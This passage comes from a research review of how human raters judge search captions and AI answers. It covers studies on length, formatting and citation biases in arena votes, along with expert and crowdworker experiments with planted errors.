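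| kept the grade, and had not needed the page | 52% |

Captions led to the wrong grade for about 28% of results. They made pages look too good only slightly more often than too bad, which fits the small average effects in the click studies. But a search engine has to rank individual pages, and an underrated page harms the ranking as much as an overrated one.

The 28% counts a change of one step on the scale the same as a change of four, so some of these errors may be trivial. Some changes may also just be inconsistency, since people don't always give the same grade twice. But judges who have just given a grade may be reluctant to change it, in which case 28% is too low. Kazai and colleagues suggest a related effect, confirmation bias, as one possible reason for the slight excess of overestimates. Another is that website owners write titles and text to look good in search results.

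Using the same judge twice does remove a larger source of noise, disagreement between people. Demeester, Aly and colleagues (2015) discuss this problem in *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement*, using data from federated search, in which one system sends a query to many search engines and merges their results. In one of their collections, assessors disagreed with each other much more than with themselves. If Kazai and colleagues had given the captions to one group and the pages to another, much of the difference between the grades would have come from using different people.

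Demeester and colleagues also question whether a grade given after reading the page is the truth about its relevance. They treat it as a prediction of what searchers would think. For each grade *i*, they define

$$p_{R|i} = P(\text{a random searcher finds the page relevant} \mid \text{an assessor gave it grade } i)$$

and estimate it from how often assessors disagree. If these probabilities are well below 1 even for the top grade, then a judge who revises a grade has moved closer to a considered opinion, but other people may not share it. The judges in Kazai's study agreed only moderately even about whole pages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.53 for pages and 0.44 for captions.

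What assessors see also affects comparisons between search engines. Demeester and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Turpin and colleagues, which compared judgments that took summaries into account with judgments of full documents alone. How effective a search system appeared depended on which information the assessors had.

For searchers, the share of disappointing pages is probably higher than 15%. The judges graded every result, but searchers open the ones that look best, and those include a disproportionate number that look better than they are. Suppose searchers open 60% of overrated results, 20% of underrated ones and 30% of the rest. Out of 100 results with the shares in the table, they would open 9 overrated pages, about 3 underrated ones and about 22 others. About 27% of the pages they opened would then be worse than they looked. (The opening rates are invented, but any rates that favour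 attractive captions push the figure in the same direction.)

The two-step design could also be used for AI answers. A rater would grade an answer, check its claims and sources, and then grade it again. The difference between the two grades would measure the gap between apparent and actual quality.

### Why query-based snippets both help and mislead

Kazai and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find which properties of queries and pages were associated with changed grades. Judges tended to overrate short pages, results with long snippets, and results for long or rare queries. They tended to underrate long pages, results with short snippets, and results for popular queries or queries phrased as questions.

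The finding on snippet length comes closer than any of the click studies to showing that people trust a cue too much. Clarke and colleagues found that long snippets attracted more clicks than very short ones, although only 54 pairs differed that much. Searchers could have been right to prefer the long ones, but Kazai's judges lowered their grades for results with long snippets after reading the pages, so they had overrated those results at first. The effect may be small, since snippet length was not among the five most important properties in the model. Nobody varied the length experimentally either, so something else about pages with long snippets could be responsible.

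The way search engines choose snippets suggests a reason. Tombros and Sanderson, in *Advantages of Query Biased Summaries in Information Retrieval*, built an early system of this kind in 1998. It gave each sentence of a document a score based on the query. If the query has *n* terms and the sentence contains *m* of them, the score is

$$\frac{m^2}{n}$$

For a four-term query, the system gave 1 point to a sentence with two of the terms and 4 points to a sentence with all four. It also added points for other features, such as words from the title, and used the highest-scoring sentences, up to five, as the summary.

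Tombros and Sanderson tested these summaries in the experiment with 20 people that Hearst describes. The participants were mostly postgraduate students. Ten saw the query-based summaries, and ten saw each document's title and opening sentences. Everybody got five queries, each with a list of 50 *Wall Street Journal* articles, and had five minutes per query to mark as many relevant articles as they could. They could also open the full text. The researchers compared the participants' choices with an existing list of relevant articles. The query-based summaries made people significantly faster and also more accurate.

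The comparison was only between query-based summaries and opening sentences, so it doesn't show that people judge as well from the summaries as from whole documents. A page that mentions the topic once can have almost as good a summary as a page devoted to it. A longer summary has room for more matching sentences, which may be why long snippets too easily convinced Kazai's judges.

A searcher also can't tell from a snippet what the rest of the page lacks. Kazai and colleagues asked judges who had changed a grade to highlight the text that explained the change. For 72% of the overrated results, the judges found nothing to highlight, in 76% of those cases because the page lacked one of the query terms. A missing term therefore explains roughly 55% of all overrated results. Kazai and colleagues suggest that search engines tell searchers which of their words a page doesn't include. When judges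 raised the grade of an underrated result but found nothing to highlight, the reason in 40% of cases was a video or something else that a snippet can't show.

Language models can also judge relevance from captions, and their errors may differ from people's. Kazai and colleagues trained two versions of a ranking model based on BERT, an early language model from Google. One version received only the query and the caption, while the other also received as much of the page as fit in its input. The extra text improved the top three results for 33% of queries and made them worse for 31%.

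When a snippet was long, reading the page tended to lower the judges' grades, but adding the page's text tended to move the result up in BERT's ranking. Kazai and colleagues think the extra words in a long snippet had lowered the model's estimate of the page's relevance. BERT is tiny by current standards, and newer models may behave differently.

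## Which surface features go with higher ratings of AI answers?

Kazai and colleagues could compare a grade for the caption with a grade for the page. Researchers studying AI answers usually have only the ratings, so they can measure which visible features go with higher ratings but not whether the answers deserved those ratings.

### Adjusting a ranking for style

Arenas turn votes into rankings with the *Bradley-Terry model*. It uses the same formula as a reward model but gives each AI model a single strength, β, instead of scoring each answer separately:

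$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The arena's software finds the strengths that best fit the votes. Style control adds a term for each surface feature:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \, \Delta_f\Big)$$

$\Delta_f$ is how much more of feature *f* A's answer has than B's, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that difference goes with winning. The software can estimate $\gamma_f$ separately from the models' strengths because each model's use of a feature, such as bold text, varies from answer to answer. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates how the models would do if their answers matched on every measured feature.

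In an invented example, suppose model A wins 55% of its votes against model B, which is odds of 1.22 to 1. A's answers typically have two standard deviations more bold text than B's, and each standard deviation raises the odds of winning by 11%. Bold text therefore multiplies A's odds by 1.11 × 1.11, or 1.23. Dividing 1.22 by 1.23 gives adjusted odds of 0.99 to 1, so the two models are nearly even.

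LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), introduced the adjustment in August 2024. The first version, described in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, covered length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. They measured length in tokens, the word fragments that models write in, and divided the difference between two answers by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. With the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

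Several arenas now make such adjustments, and some cover more than length and formatting. LMArena developed a version for emotional tone. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added two terms for votes that it collects in the middle of ordinary chats, because these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. But in August 2025 Arena returned its leaderboard for models that search the web to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't adjust for style, because style had different effects there and it wanted to study them first.

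### What wins votes in a French arena

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the method to Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They analysed 137,293 French-language votes on 116 models, leaving out ties, and measured only the text on the screen when the person voted. Besides length and five kinds of formatting, they measured readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. They measured variety of vocabulary as the share of distinct words in each run of 50 words, which hardly depends on the answer's length.

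The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer. A standard deviation here is roughly the typical difference between the two answers in a pair. All figures control for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
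| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

The figures shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. Long answers tend to have headings, lists and bold text, so the figure for a feature tested alone includes some of the others' association with ratings. For lists, the association is ten times as large when they are tested alone as it is in the last column. Even the last column shows only one way of dividing the association among the features, and Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading any figure as a feature's own effect. They trust the results for bold text and vocabulary most, because these changed least when they varied the analysis.

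The associations are modest. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 52.6%. The corresponding chance is 53.9% for vocabulary and 52.0% for length. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all three would win about 58% of the time.

Small advantages can still matter in a ranking, because they recur over thousands of votes and many models have similar scores. On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means tenfold odds, an 11% increase in the odds equals 18 points. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) ranks models in another arena, and only nine points separate third place from sixth. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting alone, Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

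Extra length helped short answers most. Among answers below the median length, each additional standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. This would be expected if length often means completeness, since a short answer is more likely to have left something out. But a simple preference for length might also weaken as answers get longer.

Voters also seemed to reward some formatting mainly where it was useful. Code blocks went with higher odds for coding requests (+13.1%) and lower odds for writing requests (−6.1%). Bold text went with higher odds for explanations, summaries and advice, but there was no detectable link for translations. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword and didn't check the sorting, so these results are tentative. If they hold up, voters aren't simply drawn to whatever stands out on the screen.

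Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations, where the person had written at least two messages before voting. These made up about 11% of the votes. In the joint model, one standard deviation more bold text went with 15.8% higher odds in single-message conversations and 3.1% higher odds in longer ones. The associations for length and vocabulary hardly changed.

One explanation is that people rely on visual cues when they know little else about a model, and less once they have seen how it handles a follow-up. If so, voters were partly using bold text in place of evidence they didn't yet have, as searchers use captions. But people who choose to continue a conversation may be more careful to begin with. The measurement could also contribute, because the researchers counted bold passages over the whole conversation, so the same difference is spread over more turns in a longer one. However,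 they added up length in the same way, and its association shrank much less.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found some of the same features in other data. It compared the answers that people preferred with those they rejected in several datasets, and reports that people favoured longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4, acting as a judge, favoured these too, along with emoji and links, which the people did not favour. Compar:IA's voters slightly favoured emoji, so that preference may vary between groups or have changed since.

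In all these studies, researchers had to think of the right features to count. *What's In My Human Feedback?* instead uses a neural network to find the features automatically. In seven datasets of human preferences, a few features that people could understand accounted for most of the pattern in the choices.

### Is the adjusted ranking a better one?

In the made-up example of tax answers, every extra 100 words went with 6 more points from the raters and 2 more from the experts. Style control uses only the raters' scores, so it would estimate the 6 points correctly but remove all of them, including the 2 that longer answers deserved. Models that write thorough answers would then score too low.

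Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better. Adjusting for length would count some of that improvement as style.

Users of Scale AI's arena preferred longer answers. An answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, which would be judging by appearance. Slower answers may also be better, because some models are slow because they reason before they answer, and in Scale AI's data this reasoning helped on harder prompts. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from second place to seventh, and part of that drop may have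 been a penalty for better answers.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared their arena rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Adjusting the rankings for formatting made the agreement slightly worse on all seven, whereas it should have improved if style mostly misled voters. On the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation over 38 models fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 with the full adjustment for length and language.

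None of the seven changes from the formatting adjustment was statistically significant. Some comparisons involved as few as ten models, and many models appear in several of them. The results are therefore weak evidence that the adjustment did harm, but they count against the idea that the raw ranking is badly distorted and the adjustment repairs it.

The result has at least two possible explanations. One is that more capable models also format their answers more. More formatting went with a higher raw rating (a correlation of 0.60), but the rating comes from the same votes, so this can't show that the models were better. Another is that the benchmarks miss much of what voters want. A person who asks for help with a letter cares about clarity and tone, and a model can be good at both without being good at mathematics.

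Style control makes only some of the rankings look more sensible. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which applies it by default, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th in July 2026. But it left the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 4th and moved the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro down from 15th to 27th. The researchers couldn't use the Epoch index to determine whether style control works, because GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium weren't among the models they could match. They recommend that arenas publish both rankings side by side.

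### What people say matters and what they reward

We can also interpret the preference for length by looking at what people say they want. In PRISM, participants rated the importance of several qualities before they saw any answers. Chen and colleagues then estimated how strongly various features of an answer went with higher scores. They compared answers to the same prompt, adjusting for the model that wrote each one and its position on the screen. They designed some features to match the qualities in the survey and added others it hadn't mentioned.

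| Feature of the answer | Matching quality in the survey | Stated importance, out of 100 | Change in score per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | none | not asked | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | helpfulness | 89.6 | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | none | not asked | +1.93 |
| Coherence | fluency | 86.8 | +1.58 |
| Cautious phrases | safety | 80.5 | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | none | not asked | −2.14 |

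Length had the strongest association with scores, although the survey hadn't mentioned it. That association, 5.56 points, is small compared with the typical 52-point gap between a participant's highest and lowest scores in a conversation. The model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen together explained 19.5% of the variation in scores. Adding all twelve text features raised this only to 25.6%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

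The answers were also very short by current standards. They came from late-2023 models with a cap on length, and half had 57 words or fewer. Compar:IA's results suggest that extra length helps most when answers are short, so people might reward it less in today's longer answers.

Counting cautious phrases is a poor way to measure safety, so the table does not show that people say they care about safety and then reward length. The measure of factuality, which participants rated at 88.7, was also poor. Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalised words, but this count was almost unrelated to how factual participants found the answers. Length was more closely related.

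A comparison between participants supports this reading. Those who prioritized a quality gave higher scores to models that *other* participants had found strong on it, but they didn't give noticeably more weight to the text feature designed to match it. So people rewarded the qualities they said they valued, as far as they could perceive them.

In written comments after their conversations, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, since Chen and colleagues' rules for spotting these requests missed about four in five of them. Participants who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight when they scored answers in other conversations. These participants were aware of their preference about length, and their scores matched it.

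Participants differed a good deal in how much they favored longer answers. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one participant in eleven preferred shorter answers. A reward model that fits a single length preference to everyone's ratings would give those people answers that are too long.

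### Experiments that change the answer

To find out whether length itself makes raters prefer an answer, researchers have to vary it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. They first had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by telling it how deep, precise and complete to be. Fifty-one lawyers compared pairs of these answers and chose the better one 66.9% of the time. But the better answer was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so the lawyers might have been choosing by length.

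Yang and colleagues then asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. The researchers kept the better answer in each pair but replaced the weaker one with a longer version, so that the weaker answer was now the longer one by about the same margin. If the better answer had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new weaker answer had about 1,800.

The better answer had won 70.3% of these comparisons, but it won only 43.7% against the longer rivals, so the lawyers now chose the weaker answer more often than not. The sample is small, but even at the low end of the margin of error, the drop is 11 percentage points.

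Yang and colleagues divided the lawyers' original preference into a part that goes with length, *L*, and a remainder, *Q*. They assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L$$

This gives an *L* of 13.3 points and a *Q* of 7.0. If two answers were equally long, preferences would therefore split about 57 to 43 in favour of the better one, and length accounts for roughly two thirds of the original preference. Because there were so few lawyers, *Q* could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points.

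This is the most worrying result so far, because these raters were experts judging work in their own profession. They took a median of just under two minutes per comparison, and each lawyer made three comparisons among the same three documents, or about six minutes in total. A typical pair differed by about 600 words, so they can't have read everything closely in that time. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have saved time by favouring longer answers.

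However, the experiment also changed the content, because Claude wrote new text to fill the extra space, and some of it may have been useful. A lawyer who wants every risk covered could sensibly prefer 1,800 average words to 1,400 excellent ones. In the original comparisons, the size of the gap in length also made no clear difference. The better answer won 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. If length swayed the lawyers, they were responding to which answer was longer, regardless of how much longer it was.

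*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to holding content fixed. Two people, including an author of the study, each read 30 pairs of answers with equivalent content and chose which answer they would rather read and use. In each pair, one answer was in plain prose and the other had headings, bullets and bold text. The two raters agreed on 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance, and showed no systematic preference for formatting.

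The test was far too small to tell whether this result really conflicts with the arena studies. Its margin of error is about 13 percentage points, while Compar:IA's association for bold text is 2.6. Two people's tastes are also weak evidence of everyone else's, and a person who knows the purpose of the study isn't an ideal participant.

Two experiments varied the explanation that came with an answer and measured trust rather than preference. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. In these cases, length or detail raised people's trust more than it helped them judge, an error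 that the arena and PRISM data can't reveal. People might not make the same error when comparing two answers side by side, because one answer may expose a mistake in the other.

In 2024 Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting in their arena. Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment in September 2026. An arena could show the same answer twice, once formatted and once plain, and count the votes. It would need about 2,900 votes to reliably detect a shift from 50% to 52.6% in vote share, and more if many people declared a tie. Compar:IA has collected about 6,500 decisive French votes a month since its launch, so the experiment would take roughly two weeks there.

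## Do raters reward citations that do not support the claims?

A citation is the part of an AI answer most like a search-result caption. It names a page and implies that the page supports the claim beside it, but a rater has to open the page to be sure. A rater who doesn't can judge the citations only by how many there are and whether the sources look familiar.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check answers from four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence beside them. The systems whose answers seemed more useful also tended to have less accurate citations. Four systems are too few to establish a pattern, and the figures are too old to describe current models, but the results raise the possibility that raters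 don't notice or don't mind bad citations.

### Votes on models that search the web

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on models that search the web before answering. Visitors to their arena saw two answers with clickable citations in the text and an expandable list of sources. The researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025.

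They added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model, as style control does. Answers with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209). So did longer answers (0.334), which have more room for citations. But both features remained significant when Arena included them together in a model of about 7,000 of the earliest votes, so length doesn't fully explain the preference for citations.

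Miroyan and colleagues checked whether citations supported the claims in 780 conversations, about 100 for each of eight kinds of request. They downloaded more than 20,000 web pages and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to split each answer into claims and pair each claim with the page it cited. The model then labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the labels.

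The number of irrelevant citations had nearly the same coefficient (0.273) as the number of supporting ones (0.285). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that voters don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, and that the mere presence of citations may influence them.

### How large is the effect?

What these coefficients mean for an answer's chance of winning depends on how the researchers scaled the features. The paper says only that it used normalised differences, following Li and colleagues, who divide the difference between two answers by their sum. If one answer has nine citations and the other six, the result is

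$$\frac{9-6}{9+6} = 0.2$$

If the coefficient of 0.209 applies directly to this number, the three extra citations raise an otherwise even chance of winning to 51.0%. Even against an answer with no citations, an answer with them would win only 55.2% of the time.

However, Li and colleagues also say that style coefficients must be normalised before they can be compared, which suggests that they also divided by the standard deviation. If so, an answer one standard deviation ahead, a fairly ordinary gap, has a 55.2% chance of being preferred. The chance is 57.1% for supporting citations and 56.8% for irrelevant ones. This reading seems more likely, but the paper doesn't confirm it.

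The two coefficients are almost equal, but the sample is too small to show that voters treat the two kinds of citation alike. If all 780 conversations had a clear winner and the coefficients are per standard deviation, the margin of error is roughly 0.14 for each coefficient and about 0.2 for the difference between them. Voters could prefer supporting citations by a fair amount without the difference being detectable in this sample. The absence of a detected effect for contradicting citations is also weak evidence that they have no effect, especially if such citations are rare.

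Suppose two answers each make six well-supported claims, and one adds three more claims with irrelevant citations. A voter who prefers the longer answer may want the three extra claims, which could be true and useful even though the cited pages don't support them. The paper doesn't mention adjusting its model for length or the number of claims. To show that voters reward a bad citation itself, researchers would have to compare the same claim with a good citation, a bad one and none.

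Miroyan and colleagues inspected the irrelevant citations and found invented connections, loosely related sources, and claims that went slightly beyond what the cited page said. A voter who skimmed the page could miss this last kind of error.

### Were voters just counting?

Other results from the same arena suggest that voters considered more than the number of citations. Models that reason before they answer cited fewer sources than similar models that don't, yet they generally did better in the votes. Miroyan and colleagues also entered a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that couldn't search the web. Against models that could, it won 90 of the 216 votes that had a winner (42%), which would be unlikely if voters relied mainly on citations.

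Accuracy on simple facts doesn't explain the votes either. The researchers gave ten of the models 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. All ten got between 89% and 93% right, but their win rates in the arena ranged from 29% to 67%. The model with the lowest win rate, a small version of GPT-4o, answered 91.2% correctly. OpenAI's models cited the fewest sources in the early data, 2 to 2.5 per answer. They may have lost votes for that reason, or because people wanted more than a correct fact. Only about a fifth of the requests in the arena were for a single fact.

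The association between citations and votes was strongest when people asked for an analysis, and not significant when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. A person who follows instructions to fix a program soon finds out whether they work, but someone who asks for an analysis of nuclear energy can't test it that way and may rely more on visible signs of research.

The layout of the citations had little effect on raters' preferences. The arena randomly displayed citations either in the model's own style or in a standard one. The standard style had a small advantage in the early data, with a coefficient of 0.044, but Miroyan and colleagues found no significant effect in the full data. Nobody randomised the number of citations, so the evidence on its effect is only correlational.

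Voters also seemed to care somewhat about which sites an answer cited. With the number of citations held constant, answers that linked to technical sites, blogs and social media got slightly more votes, and answers that linked to Wikipedia got slightly fewer (−0.071). This resembles the earlier finding that captions containing the word "wikipedia" got fewer clicks. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question and are a poor source for recent events. In such cases voters were right to prefer the other answer. For example, on a question about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia and the winner cited the sports pages of a news outlet.

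### Researchers are more selective

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern among scientists voting on two models' answers to questions about scientific literature. The first phase had 102 voters, all researchers with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. For every question, the software retrieved up to 30 relevant passages from papers and gave the same ones to both models. It also removed bold text and other formatting from the answers.

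Zhao and colleagues had a language model, o4-mini, label the citations behind 3,000 votes. They used the same kind of statistical model as Miroyan and colleagues, but put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting) |
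| Contradicting citations | not significant | counted with irrelevant |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers favoured answers with well-supported claims and marked down answers with unsupported ones. The number of citations hardly mattered. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer with more unsupported citations would win about 46% of the time against an otherwise equal answer.

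Merging irrelevant and contradictory citations into one category makes the contrast with Search Arena less certain. Scientists might penalize contradictory citations severely and ignore irrelevant ones, and the combined coefficient would still be negative. This could explain the whole result only if contradictory citations were fairly common.

### When more citations lower the chance of winning

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons. They left out ties and any pair in which an answer had no citations. They didn't check whether the sources supported the claims, but they separated the number of citations from the variety of sources, which they measured as

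$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four papers once each has four citations and a variety of 2. If it cites each of those papers twice, it has eight citations, but the variety is still 2. If it cites eight papers once each, the variety rises to 3.

One standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. One standard deviation more variety raised it by 1.8 points, though the low end of the margin of error is close to zero.

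With variety held constant, extra citations mostly repeat papers already cited, so the penalty for them doesn't show that scientists dislike well-referenced answers. Citing a new paper increases both the number and the variety of citations, so the bonus for variety offsets some or all of the penalty for number. This may be why the number of citations seemed to have almost no effect when Zhao and colleagues considered it without variety. Scientists have good reason to dislike repeated references, because they make an answer harder to read and add no new evidence.

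Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level expertise. More variety raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points, and more citations lowered it by 6.5 points. Mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered it by 10.1 points. Annotators could see these mismatches without opening a source, so the penalty doesn't prove that they checked any. Penalising a missing reference is still sensible, because the model may have invented the citation.

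### Why the two analyses of SciArena differ on length

Zhao and colleagues found that longer answers won more often, while Hou and colleagues found that longer answers had a slight disadvantage of 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Neither paper explains the difference, but the most likely cause is that Hou and colleagues' model also included an estimate of how much of each answer's content was missing from the other answer. One standard deviation more of this unique content raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points.

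Longer answers usually contain more content that their rivals lack, so Zhao and colleagues' coefficient for length includes the value of that content. Hou and colleagues' model has a separate measure of unique content that captures much of this value, so its coefficient for length mainly describes extra words that say little new. Scientists might well prefer answers with more unique content but be indifferent to those extra words.

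Whether the results conflict again depends on how the coefficient is scaled. Hou and colleagues' margin of error runs from −3.4 to +1.0 points. If the coefficient of 0.141 is per standard deviation, it amounts to about 3.5 points, well outside that range. If it applies directly to the relative difference, an answer 35% longer than its rival gains about half a point, which is within the range.

### Is it expertise?

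Scientists' knowledge of their field is the obvious explanation for the gap between the two arenas. They may recognise a paper from its authors and year, and know without opening it that it doesn't show what the answer claims. They were also fairly consistent. When a second scientist judged 400 of SciArena's comparisons, they agreed with the first 82% of the time. In Search Arena, expert annotators agreed with the original voters on 68% of a sample of 100, excluding ties. But the questions there were more varied, and perhaps only the person who asked knew what they wanted.

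But experts are also impressed by long lists of references. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a separate platform called ScienceArena, where PhD students and faculty members vote on the work of AI research systems. For literature reviews, voters consistently favored answers with more citations, even when those answers discussed each source only briefly, and answers that interpreted fewer works in more depth often lost. The paper attributes this to a visual bias, in which voters take frequent references as a sign of expertise.

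The evidence for that interpretation is weak. *OmniScientist* doesn't report the number of votes or estimate the size of the effect, and it doesn't adjust for length. In one of its examples, the losing literature review had only five citations. That may be too few for readers who want to know what has been written, so the task explains this preference at least as well as a bias does.

Differences in the questions don't easily explain the gap between Search Arena and SciArena. Most of SciArena's questions ask for an explanation of a concept, the state of a field or its open problems. The closest category in Search Arena is analysis, where citations correlated most strongly with votes. If the type of question were the main cause, scientists should have rewarded the number of citations more than the public did, but they rewarded it less.

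Access to the sources isn't an obvious explanation either, since both groups could look them up. The groups may have differed in how much effort they were willing to make. SciArena's first voters had agreed to take part in a study and had been through training, while visitors to Search Arena could vote and leave. No study here recorded how many raters opened a source, so this is a guess.

A less obvious explanation is that the number of citations can reflect how much research a model did in Search Arena, but not in SciArena. In Search Arena, some models read many more web pages than others. One version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro retrieved more material and cited more sources than the standard version, and its win rate was 63.9%, compared with 57.6%. In SciArena, both models receive the same passages, so an answer with more citations has no more research behind it. In lens model terms, the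 cue is probably more valid in Search Arena, so its voters had better reason to use it.

That could justify some of the public's preference for citations in general, but it doesn't easily justify rewarding irrelevant ones. The best evidence on irrelevant citations is still the 780 labelled conversations from Search Arena and the 3,000 labelled votes from SciArena. The two datasets give opposite results, but they differ in who voted, how the models found their sources and how the researchers grouped the labels. Together they suggest that some raters penalise bad citations and that ordinary arena voters may well not. Larger samples would help, and enough votes exist to build them, since Arena (2026) had counted 183,043 in its search arena by late January.

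An experiment would help more, and Hou and colleagues ran one on four language models acting as judges, altering only the answers' reference lists. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles lowered the judges' chance of choosing an answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that the titles no longer matched their links, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the judges. The judges couldn't open the links, so they had little chance of noticing the swap. Human raters can, so an arena could show some voters an answer with its real links and others the same answer with the links swapped, then compare how often each version wins.

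## Do raters approve wrong answers that look right?

Swapping links would be a good test because the researchers would know which version is worse. In a few existing experiments on raters, the researchers did know this, either because they had planted the mistakes or because somebody had checked the answers.

### Planted mistakes

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and some had the right content in the faulty English of a language learner. GPT-4 wrote each kind at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited any that lacked the intended mistakes.

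A group of 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts judged a sample of 200 pairs, spending about two minutes on each pair. The questions needed no special knowledge, and these people qualified by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the scale chatbot arenas usually use. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

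| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The crowdworkers rated answers with several major errors 55 points higher than short correct ones, so they would choose the wrong answer about 58% of the time. But the experts would choose the short correct answer about 69% of the time.

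The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points with the crowdworkers and 133 with the experts, while major errors lowered it by 66 points with the crowdworkers and 270 with the experts. Crowdworkers clicking without reading alone wouldn't explain this pattern, because random clicking would shrink all the differences in the table by a similar proportion. The experts' ratings are rough, since some kinds of answer appeared in only about 28 of their comparisons, but the crowdworkers seem to have responded to length about as strongly as the experts did and to falsehood much less.

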